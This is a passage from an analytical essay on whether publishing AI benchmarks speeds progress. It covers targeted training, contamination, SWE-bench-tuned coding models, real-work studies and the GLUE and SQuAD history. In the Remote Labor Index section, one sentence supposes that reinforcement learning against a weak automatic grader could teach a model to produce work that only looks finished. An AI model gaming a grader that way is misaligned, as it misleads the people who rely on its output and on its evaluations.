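The timing still suggests that releasing a benchmark isn't enough to make developers target it. If it were, the older models should have been well prepared too. Something else seems to have changed in 2023. One possibility is the launch that year of the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked open models by both benchmarks, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

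The result changes little with the exact cutoff date. Moving it to September 2023 or January 2024 leaves newer models ahead by 6 to 7 points on MMLU and 15 to 16 on GSM8K, and equal training again removes most of the lead. The researchers also compared models trained on both English and Chinese text with those trained mainly on English, regardless of date. The bilingual models led by 9 and 12 points, respectively, until all the models had the same training. The two ways of grouping the models overlap, but this still suggests that developers' choices matter more than the date.

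Newer models also led older ones on five later or harder benchmarks. On GPQA and MuSR (reasoning about short stories), equal training reduced leads of about 1.5 points to almost nothing. On MMLU-Pro, it reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. One reason may be that MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut each question to four options, equal training reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6.

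Most of the newer models came out before MMLU-Pro, so their developers can't have been targeting it. Practice for older multiple-choice tests had carried over to MMLU-Pro. Releasing a benchmark in a familiar format may therefore add little, because models are already prepared for it. Models can gain more from practice on an unfamiliar format, but much of that gain may be skill with the format.

### Matching pretraining data to benchmarks

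Task training can also begin much earlier, with the choice of web pages for pretraining. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study by researchers at Apple, describes a way to choose pages that resemble a benchmark:

1. Take practice questions from the benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and convert each into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content have similar numbers.
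2. For each practice question, rank the documents by similarity.
3. Score each document by the best rank it gets from any question. A page that closely matches one question therefore beats a page that loosely matches many.
4. Train a small classifier to recognise the top 10% of documents, and run it on the whole collection.
5. Keep the documents with the highest scores, up to 10% of the total text.

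This method depends directly on a benchmark's release because it needs example questions. The researchers took these from the benchmarks' practice sets, and found that using the test questions instead would have made almost no difference.

Researchers trained more than 500 models and first filtered training text to target ten common benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. With this filter, a model needed only 35% to 55% as much computing power to reach a given average score on those ten as it did with the best existing filters. A model with 7 billion parameters and a large training set averaged 66.5% with the targeted filter, 64.8% with a strong standard filter and 63.3% with unfiltered text.

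On 39 other benchmarks, the model trained for the first ten averaged 44.2%, while the one that used the standard filter averaged 46.3%. Targeting the ten benchmarks therefore raised the average score on them by 1.7 points but lowered it by 2.1 points on the other 39, even though the ten covered world knowledge, common sense and language understanding.

Targeting one benchmark at a time made the trade-off much larger. The table shows results for models with a tenth as much training text.

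| Benchmark targeted | MMLU | HellaSwag | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 28.7% | 61.5% | 15.6% | 54.1% |
| MMLU | 53.0% | 50.8% | 25.3% | 56.9% |
| TriviaQA | 42.2% | 50.4% | 48.8% | 58.7% |
| All ten | 48.9% | 59.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

A model trained on unfiltered text averaged 56.0%. Of the ten models each trained to target a single benchmark, five had a lower average. The one targeting HellaSwag scored barely better than guessing on MMLU. But targeting one set of science questions also improved scores on other science questions.

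Targeting a wide range of benchmarks worked better. When the researchers targeted the 39 other benchmarks and tested the model on the original ten, it averaged 60.9%, nearly 5 points more than a model trained on unfiltered text, although none of the ten had influenced the choice of pages. Targeting five benchmarks instead of one didn't help, but scores then rose fairly steadily as the researchers added more. This is good evidence that targeting can improve general ability if the targets are varied enough.

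With the larger training set, however, targeting the 39 benchmarks gave 65.0% on the original ten, only 0.2 points above the standard filter and 1.7 above unfiltered text. The standard filter also depends on benchmarks, because its designers chose it by testing candidates on them. Having some benchmarks may therefore help much more than adding one to a long list. Even in the smaller experiment, the gain of nearly 5 points averages only about 0.13 points for each of the 39 benchmarks.

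These were English-only models at the pretraining stage, and later training could change the results. The best share of text to keep also rose with model size, from about 3% for the smallest models to an estimated 30% for much larger ones, so very narrow selection probably makes less sense for a leading company's biggest models.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports a test with a partly trained model. Two runs continued its training with the same amount of text, some of it from the same pool, but that part was selected to address the model's weaknesses only in the targeted run. The targeted run gained about one point on each of two mathematics benchmarks, MathQA and MATH, and ended ahead of the untargeted run on both. It lost one point on GSM8K, where the untargeted run gained slightly. Scores on 11 general benchmarks mostly moved by about a point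 or less. The gains were small, but the targeting affected less than half of the training text.

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that data aligned with benchmarks raises narrow scores while holding back broader learning. Their controlled experiment is only indirect evidence because they didn't train the model toward a real benchmark. They spent half of a small model's training on either heavily repeated text or simplified text, as stand-ins for what targeting a benchmark does to training data.

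### Answers that survive rewording

Researchers rarely know what a model's training data contained, so studying contamination requires a different experiment. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks that no model could solve by reasoning. Each task offers four plausible values to insert into a program, and the correct value depends on a private list that matches codes to values. A model that hasn't been exposed to the list can only guess, so any accuracy above 25% comes from exposure to the answers.

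Singh split the tasks into halves and trained two add-ons (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour) for each model. Add-on A was trained on the answers to one half and add-on B on the answers to the other. Every task therefore has one score from an add-on trained on its answer and one from an add-on that wasn't, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain a gap between the two scores. Singh did this for two models and two programming languages, with 16 attempts per task. Singh then repeated the tests after rewording the tasks and after changing the layout of their data or programming interface.

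| Model and language | Gain on original tasks (points) | After rewording | After changing the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Average | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Rewording removed almost none of the gain, and about two thirds remained after the structure changed. A model with memorised answers and no extra ability could therefore pass a contamination test that only paraphrases old questions, so detecting memorisation requires questions with new answers.

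The gains are less useful for estimating how much leaks inflate real scores. Singh repeated each training record 32 times, which would increase the effect, but also ran the add-ons at less than half strength, which would probably reduce it. On real benchmarks, a model may be able to work out many of the answers without a leak, so a leak would raise its score less.

### Coding models tuned for SWE-bench

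Companies have spent heavily on coding practice tasks that resemble a benchmark. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that other teams had trained to fix software problems like those in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers wrote three new sets of tasks using Django, the software project that supplies 46% of that benchmark. The models had to write a missing method (a self-contained piece of code), finish a half-written one, or find and repair a broken one. The researchers also tested the models on recent problems from LiveCodeBench.

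The table shows how many points each model gained or lost relative to the model it was built from.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Finish a method | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
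| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

In the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench Verified, scores fell in 18 and rose in 10. Shibaev and colleagues conclude that the training produced specialists rather than better programmers. They saw the same pattern when they trained two models on their own Django tasks. Each model improved by 5 to 23 points on the kind of task it practised, but 13 of 18 scores on other tasks fell.

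The count of 18 to 10 overstates how uniformly bad the results are. Two of the models, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, sometimes failed to follow the new tasks' instructions, and without them the count is a nearly even 11 to 9. Six of the seven models also got slightly better at writing a missing method, although six got worse at finishing a partial one and six got worse at repair. Each model had only one attempt at each of 359 Django tasks, so changes of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

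The Django tasks also require a single reply, whereas in SWE-bench a model works through many steps, searching files and running programs. A model could therefore have become much better at multi-step work without improving on the Django tasks. That improvement might help with other long software tasks, which the study didn't include. So the results are good evidence against claims of general coding ability, but they don't show that the SWE-bench gains are worthless.

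DeepSWE-Preview held up best. Its developers used reinforcement learning and started from a newer model than the other teams did. Either could explain the better result, but with only one such model, both explanations are guesses. The researchers also accept that leading companies' models have improved across many kinds of coding.

### How much targeting alone can add

The gain depends mostly on how well prepared a model already is. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining before they began to beat guessing on MMLU. With additional training on 64,000 multiple-choice questions, they needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰, or about one twenty-third as many. If a model has never been trained on a type of task, a little training on it can raise the model's score as much as making the model far larger.

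The SWE-bench gains are similar. SWE-agent-LM-32B went from 7.0% to 40.2%, a rise of 2.2 log-odds. At the pace Ho and colleagues measured, the leading models would take about a year to improve that much on a benchmark with a steepness of 4. A small team achieved this gain by training an existing open model on the right kind of example.

Models that are already well prepared for a benchmark gain much less from training toward it. The newer models in the MMLU and GSM8K experiments benefited little from the extra practice, and the two studies of pretraining data found gains of one or two points over good alternatives. A leading company that already trains on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and coding would probably gain a few points by targeting another benchmark in the same style, but could gain 20 or more on a new kind of task.

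This suggests that practice mostly gives scores a one-time boost. Once a model is used to the task, more practice of the same kind adds little, and progress again depends on general improvements. If a benchmark's release led developers to give their models this practice, higher scores would come some months sooner, but progress would not be permanently faster.

Reinforcement learning may be an exception, because companies can keep adding harder tasks as a model improves. None of these experiments tests that at close to the scale of the leading companies. Outside researchers usually can't retrain those companies' models. In the first version of their paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that correcting for training on private task data would be difficult. The largest model in their study has 70 billion parameters and dates from July 2023.

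## Whether gains carry over to untargeted tests and to real work

Outside researchers can also check how well the leading companies' models do on tests that developers don't advertise and on paid work. If a benchmark's release led to real gains in ability, some of those gains should show up in both.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

Ho and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using their capability scale. They searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and treated any benchmark with a published score as targeted. They then followed these steps:

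1. Keep only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks. Compare them with the ten unreported ones that had scores for the most models.
2. Estimate each model's capability once from the reported set and once from the unreported set. To put both estimates in the same units, include one benchmark, the anchor, in both sets.
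3. Subtract one estimate from the other. Repeat with each benchmark as the anchor and average the results.
4. For each anchor, split the other benchmarks into two random groups 100 times to see how large a difference chance produces.

Models' measured capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported set. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year of progress (two months), which matches the rate of 0.69 units a year they found after April 2024. At their main rate of 0.55 units a year, it is about two and a half months. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on the anchor, so random groups of benchmarks fairly often differed by at least as much.

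The gap is small compared with several years of progress, but it could still matter on a single benchmark. With a steepness of 4, an extra 0.12 units would raise a score from 50% to 62%. The test could also have missed a larger gap. If the chance differences follow a bell curve, the gap would have needed to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to five and a half months of progress, to reach statistical significance.

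The definition of targeting is also crude. A benchmark that one company mentioned once counts the same as SWE-bench Verified, and a company may train for a benchmark without publishing a score. These errors would make the targeted and untargeted sets look more alike than they are. Selective reporting of flattering scores would make them look more different, even without any special training.

Spillover is a more serious problem. Ho and colleagues list OSWorld as reported and OSUniverse as unreported, but both test whether a model can operate a computer through its graphical interface, so practice for one should help with the other. The gap between reported and unreported benchmarks would therefore be small if developers had not targeted the reported ones, but also if they had targeted them heavily and this had produced broad ability.

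The formula also hides any boost that all models share, so the comparison can detect targeting only where some models gained more than others. If special training added 0.5 log-odds to every model's score on one reported benchmark, the fit would treat that benchmark as easier and leave every model's estimated capability unchanged. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the leading developers weren't tuning their models both very heavily and unevenly to the benchmarks they advertise, but weak evidence on whether benchmarks as a group had sped up progress.

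### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which might suggest that gains carry over between them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used factor analysis to measure how strong this pattern is. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why many scores move together. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main results use 96 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

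Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. By the statistical rule Zhu had chosen in advance, only one factor was worth keeping. Zhu extracted three anyway to measure how dominant the first was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. Zhu notes that Ryan Kearns found a similar 72% on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Other studies have found three or eight factors, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

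A model's release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then removed the part of each score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the share might not have fallen. When Zhu kept only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Either way, a large common factor remained, so among models of the same age, one that is ahead on mathematics will probably also be ahead on coding.

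Either general ability or broad targeting could produce this factor. Suppose scores on mathematics, coding and chemistry tests all rise by 1.0 log-odds a year. General progress might have caused the whole rise, or it might have added 0.4 to each score while developers bought separate practice tasks for each subject and gained another 0.6. Factor analysis can't distinguish the two cases because the scores are identical. The scores would differ only on a test that nobody had practised for, where they would rise by 1.0 in the first case and 0.4 in the second.

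Adjusting for release date doesn't solve this, because it removes real progress along with any growth in targeting. The remaining variation is also ambiguous, because a company with more money can both train a better general model and buy more practice tasks in every subject. In the controlled experiments on targeting, giving every model practice for every test made the tests' rankings of the models agree more.

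Targeting is easier to see when companies focus on different abilities. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second pattern in the scores, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which Burnham called "Claudiness". A company's priorities can show up as a separate factor when its rivals have different priorities, but priorities that all companies share become part of the common factor.

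Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks are meant to represent paid work or the use of software tools. They didn't form a separate factor, and a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in scores on these four. Using three factors raised this to 81%, although the simple average did better with some prediction methods. So the general trend predicts scores on work-like benchmarks well. But these four are also public, so developers can practise for them.

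### When developers lost a better coding model

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied real work by using an unplanned interruption in access to a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control order cut off all customers for 19 days. Most of the model's users went back to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The developers and their projects stayed the same while the model changed, and the developers did not choose when to switch.

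Hua studied proposed code changes, called pull requests, on the code-sharing site GitHub and measured the share that were merged (accepted into the project) within a week. Claude's coding tool can add a line naming the model it used, which let Hua identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5.

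Hua used a difference-in-differences design with a reversal. Hua averaged the merge rates from before and after the ban, when Fable 5 was available, and subtracted the rate during the ban. Hua then subtracted the same difference for the comparison group. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

Hua also studied developers who moved to a newer Claude model in 2026. Across five upgrades, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Unlike the ban, these upgrades were the developers' own choice.

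Fable 5's lead on SWE-Bench Pro is 0.58 log-odds. The table shows how much we should have expected each outcome to change if a gain of that size carried over in full. The first row allows for developers not using Fable 5 for everything. Fable 5's share of their pull requests was on average 54 percentage points higher when they had access than during the ban.

| Outcome | Starting rate | Change if the whole gain carried over (points) | Measured change (points) |
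|---|---|---|---|
| Merged within a week, access to Fable 5 | 93% | +1.7 | +1.4 (−1.4 to +4.3) |
| Merged within a week, after an upgrade | 95% | +2.1 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |
| Failed an automatic check, after an upgrade | 19% | −7.4 | +0.3 (−1.4 to +2.0) |

This is only a rough guide. Hua warns against comparing benchmark points directly with merge-rate points, and converting to log-odds doesn't make the tasks alike. Still, almost every pull request was already being accepted, so even complete carry-over would have added less than two points to the merge rate in the Fable 5 comparison. The estimated gain of 1.4 points is close to that, but is also compatible with no effect.

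The upgrades are stronger evidence that benchmark gains didn't carry over in full. New models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the ones they replaced, and even half the gain assumed in the table would fall outside both intervals. The result for automatic checks, which run a project's tests on the new code, is the strongest evidence because failures were common enough to leave much room for improvement. But some checks fail for reasons that no model can fix, so the expected drop in failures would be smaller.

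Merging is also a weak measure of quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied. The model is named in the descriptions of only about 1% of merged pull requests made with the tool, so the developers studied may not be typical.

Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly hand over tasks the older model could already do. If so, the new model's extra ability is real, but these developers had little use for it yet. They may also have finished work faster in ways that merge rates don't measure. Developers who upgraded merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A true gain of 5% per upgrade is well within that interval, and four such upgrades would compound to 22%.

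### Complete freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable picture of progress. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had done them for clients, in areas such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

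In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By summer 2026, Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch announcement.

Progress was very fast but fairly steady across the two periods. The scores rose 14 points in the first and 25 in the last few months, which looks like an acceleration, but in log-odds the gains were 2.0 and then 1.3. Dating the first score by the paper and the next two by the launches of the two Claude models gives a little over 3 log-odds a year in both periods.

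Some of the rise probably came from better testing conditions. For the summer results, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, agents had more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised the work so that the first could revise it. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same update, adds that Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project while the other models had $50. In that round, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Running the 2025 agents with the same tools and budgets would show how much of the rise came from the models.

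Developers can also target the index itself, and Anthropic now advertises its score. Of the 240 projects, 230 are private, but companies can practise on similar work. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each existing sample. At that price, a developer could buy 5,000 projects for about $205,000, before cleanup costs.

That practice would be harder to grade. The Chinese account reports that automatic graders tuned on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. Reinforcement learning against such a grader could teach a model to produce work that only looks finished. Narrow fitting therefore seems less likely on the index than on a coding benchmark with automatic tests. Even if developers did practise for the index, a model that can complete two in five unseen freelance projects has gained an ability people would pay for.

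The projects are still easier to hand over than many jobs, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs conversation with a client and required each brief to contain everything needed. Results were less impressive when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, even though the six included the top two models on its capability index.

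### More code, but only a few more releases

Even a model that does good work may not increase what an organisation produces. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, combining public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who don't seem to use AI today may be using it privately.

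The coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone until a task is finished. Commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers added agents that work alongside them, and 180% with all three. Using all three raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50%, and software releases by 30%.

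Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production needs both the output of the stage before and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review it and prepare it for release. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

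Here A is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If code rises by 180%, to 2.8, and human effort stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a very large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in output, even if all the code is good.

Another possible explanation for the data is that AI leads people to write more code that isn't worth releasing, or to save their work in smaller pieces. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly. They found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. Either many of the new apps weren't very good, or users take time to find them.

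### Telling a bottleneck from a lack of ability

A bottleneck should look different from a failure of benchmark gains to carry over. Suppose AI tools raise a team's proposed changes from 40 to 80 a week, but its reviewers have time for only 50. If the changes are good, reviewers will accept the usual share of those they read and the unread ones will pile up, so hiring more reviewers would raise output. If the tools do well on benchmarks but badly on the team's own code, reviewers will reject more changes or send them back, and hiring more reviewers would help much less.

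By this standard, the review process can't explain Hua's results, because nearly all authors merged their own pull requests, and the median one took under half an hour to merge. Either the tasks were too easy for the better model to make a difference, or its advantage on SWE-Bench Pro didn't carry over to them. To find out which, researchers could give both models the same sample of developers' hardest unfinished tasks and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

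Demirer and colleagues' results are more consistent with bottlenecks, because pull requests rose about 2.5-fold while releases rose only 1.3-fold. But their main estimates compare developers who adopt AI tools with developers who don't, so they don't show how much a higher benchmark score adds to output. The estimates also cover only public activity, so they would miss any improvements companies make to internal software with the same tools.

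The Remote Labor Index mostly avoids the problem because an agent does the whole project without needing a colleague's approval. When an agent fails, it is usually because it couldn't do part of the work with the tools and budget it had. The index's rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore better evidence of growing ability than the number of software releases, which can lag for years while companies change how they review, test and sell what their tools produce.

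## GLUE, SuperGLUE and SQuAD: language benchmarks from 2016 to 2021

The language benchmarks of 2016 to 2021 are probably the best-known case of AI systems beating tests soon after their release. Researchers stopped competing on them years ago, so the full history is available. Many of the tasks are also much older than the benchmarks that made them famous, so we can compare old and new tasks during the same period of rapid progress.

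### What the benchmarks asked

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and a question asks what causes precipitation to fall. The main score, F1, gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "within a cloud" and a system answers "cloud", its F1 is 67%, because it included no wrong words but missed one of the two words that count (the scoring ignores "a").

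Two years later, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added over 50,000 questions that their passages don't answer. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales, and the question asks for the treaty's name. The passage doesn't give it, but it names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which a system might wrongly pick. The new version became SQuAD 2.0, and the old one is known as SQuAD 1.1.

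Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, combined nine existing tasks into one average score. Most of them involve comparing two sentences. Suppose the councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence. Does it follow that the demonstrators feared violence? (It doesn't, because "they" are the councilmen.)

When systems had little room left to improve on GLUE, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) put together eight harder tasks in *SuperGLUE*. In an example from one task, a person's body casts a shadow over the grass, and the system has to choose whether the likelier cause is that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass.

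### Scores and dates

Six language models mark the main steps. Peters, Neumann and colleagues introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018). OpenAI introduced GPT in June 2018, and Google introduced BERT that October (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). *RoBERTa* (2019) describes Facebook's retrained version of BERT. Google introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), and Microsoft introduced DeBERTa the following year (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

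| | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2016 | June 2018 | April 2018 | May 2019 |
| Best baseline in the original paper | 51.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| Human baseline | 86.8, later 91.2 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| ELMo (February 2018) | 87.4 | 66.3 | 70.0 | – |
| GPT (June 2018) | – | – | 72.8 | – |
| BERT (October 2018) | 93.2 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 69.0 |
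| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 94.6* | 89.8 | 88.5 | 84.6 |
| T5 (October 2019) | 96.2* | – | 90.3 | 88.9 |
| DeBERTa (June 2020, enlarged by January 2021) | 95.5* | 90.7* | 90.0* | 90.3 |
| A system had passed the human baseline by | November 2017 or October 2018 | July 2019 | July 2019 | December 2020 |

Scores with an asterisk are from practice questions with public answers, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. Some of the other scores come from combining several copies of a model, which usually adds a point or so.

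SQuAD 1.1 has two dates because it has two human baselines. The original baseline of 86.8 came from comparing workers' answers with each other, and the official figure later became 91.2. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, reported a human score of 80.7 on SQuAD using another method. The choice of baseline changes the benchmark's lifespan by almost a year.

The date when a model passed people on SuperGLUE is almost as questionable. On 29 December 2020, a single DeBERTa model averaged 89.9 against 89.8 for people, but it trailed them on five of the eight tasks. Its lead came mostly from MultiRC, a reading task on which it was 9 points ahead. On the other seven tasks, people averaged 93.1 and DeBERTa 91.9. T5's developers had already suspected that the scoring of MultiRC and one other reading task favoured machine-generated answers.

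### A method that came before GLUE

All six models first learn from a large amount of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Each then learns a particular task from labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning. ELMo is a partial exception, since other models used its output as part of their input. BERT's pretraining text contained 3.3 billion words, while fine-tuning it for any of the tasks took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Because every task shares the pretraining stage, which takes far more computation, an improvement there can raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

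Early versions of the method came before GLUE. In 2015, Andrew Dai and Quoc Le pretrained a language model and then fine-tuned it, work that Peters and colleagues cite. ELMo's SQuAD result dates from November 2017, five months before GLUE. The ELMo paper reported gains on six tasks, including a 2003 test of finding names in news articles, and GLUE's baselines included ELMo. GPT came out less than two months after GLUE, hardly enough time for GLUE to have inspired it.

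If each benchmark's release had caused its own surge, scores on older datasets should have risen little in 2018. The table shows how much BERT improved on the best earlier score for each task that Devlin and colleagues measured by accuracy or F1. Log-odds are only approximate for F1.

| Dataset | Data from | Best earlier score | BERT | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (names in news) | 2003 | 93.1 | 92.8 | −0.05 |
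| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 2005 | 86.0 | 89.3 | 0.31 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another) | 2005–2009 | 61.7 | 70.1 | 0.38 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | 2013 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 0.31 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | 91.7 | 93.2 | 0.22 |
| QNLI (SQuAD questions, reformatted) | 2016 | 87.4 | 92.7 | 0.60 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2017–2018 | 70.3 | 72.1 | 0.09 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 2017–2018 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 0.35 |
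| SQuAD 2.0 | 2018 | 78.0 | 83.1 | 0.33 |
| SWAG (likely next event) | 2018 | 78.0 | 86.3 | 0.57 |

BERT's gains have little to do with the age of the datasets. MRPC, RTE and SST-2 were between 5 and 13 years old and gained about as much as MNLI and SQuAD 2.0. The oldest dataset is the only one with no gain, but the system that BERT failed to beat on it also used a pretrained language model. The gain on SWAG is large partly because its adversarial filter used weak models.

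Scores on SQuAD 2.0 and SWAG, which were never part of GLUE, rose just as much as scores on old GLUE datasets such as RTE. This strongly suggests that a shared method drove the gains, though GLUE might have contributed by reviving interest in the old datasets. Ott and colleagues' survey also found that large gains in language clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019.

Much of the later progress came from more data and larger models. RoBERTa kept BERT's design but trained for longer on about ten times as much text. It scored 89.4 on SQuAD 2.0's practice questions, compared with BERT's 81.8. On RACE, a set of school reading exams that isn't part of any of these benchmarks, it scored 83.2%, compared with BERT's 72.0%. On SuperGLUE, the version of T5 with 60 million parameters scored 63.3, while the one with 11 billion scored 88.9.

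T5's developers also ran an experiment that nearly separates the benchmarks' influence from that of ordinary text. They pretrained models on a mix of unlabelled text and labelled tasks, including those in GLUE and SuperGLUE, then fine-tuned them on one task at a time.

| What the pretraining mixture contained | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text and all the tasks | 83.1 | 71.0 |
| Unlabelled text and all the tasks except the one tested | 82.0 | 71.7 |
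| All the tasks, but no unlabelled text | 79.9 | 65.4 |

Leaving out the target task made little difference, while leaving out the ordinary text lowered scores by 3 to 6 points. Every model was still fine-tuned on the target task at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do without any training data from the benchmark.

### Fast gains right after SQuAD's releases

SQuAD's history gives more support to the idea that releasing a benchmark speeds progress. The best F1 rose from 51.0 in June 2016 to 77.8 in November, a gain of 1.2 log-odds in five months. Over the next year, which included ELMo, it rose by only 0.7 log-odds.

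Much of that first rise probably came from replacing a weak baseline. Rajpurkar and colleagues had used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and limited its answers to phrases that a grammar program had marked out. Those phrases included only 77% of the correct answers, so the baseline could not get the rest exactly right. More capable neural networks already existed, and researchers only had to train them on SQuAD.

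Releasing SQuAD gave developers training data as well as a target. It came with about 88,000 training questions, and the full dataset was almost a hundred times the size of earlier handwritten reading datasets. Its designers hoped it would drive progress in reading comprehension, as ImageNet had in its own field. The same questions might have helped just as much without a leaderboard or a human score to beat.

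We can roughly compare progress without BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and SQuAD 1.1. In SQuAD 2.0's first six months, the best single-system score without BERT rose from 66.3 to 78.0, a gain of 0.59 log-odds. On SQuAD 1.1, the best score without BERT rose by only 0.46 log-odds in the 13 months to December 2018. Progress was almost three times as fast on the newly released questions, even though both versions use the same kind of passages.

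This is decent evidence that the release raised scores, but it exaggerates the effect. The 2.0 baseline was an existing design with an added option to decline to answer, so the first teams to work on it could make some quick improvements. Rajpurkar and colleagues also made version 2.0 the main test on the official leaderboard, which probably drew people away from 1.1 and slowed progress there. A difference-in-differences comparison would count that slowdown as part of the gain on 2.0.

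### What a shared leaderboard changed

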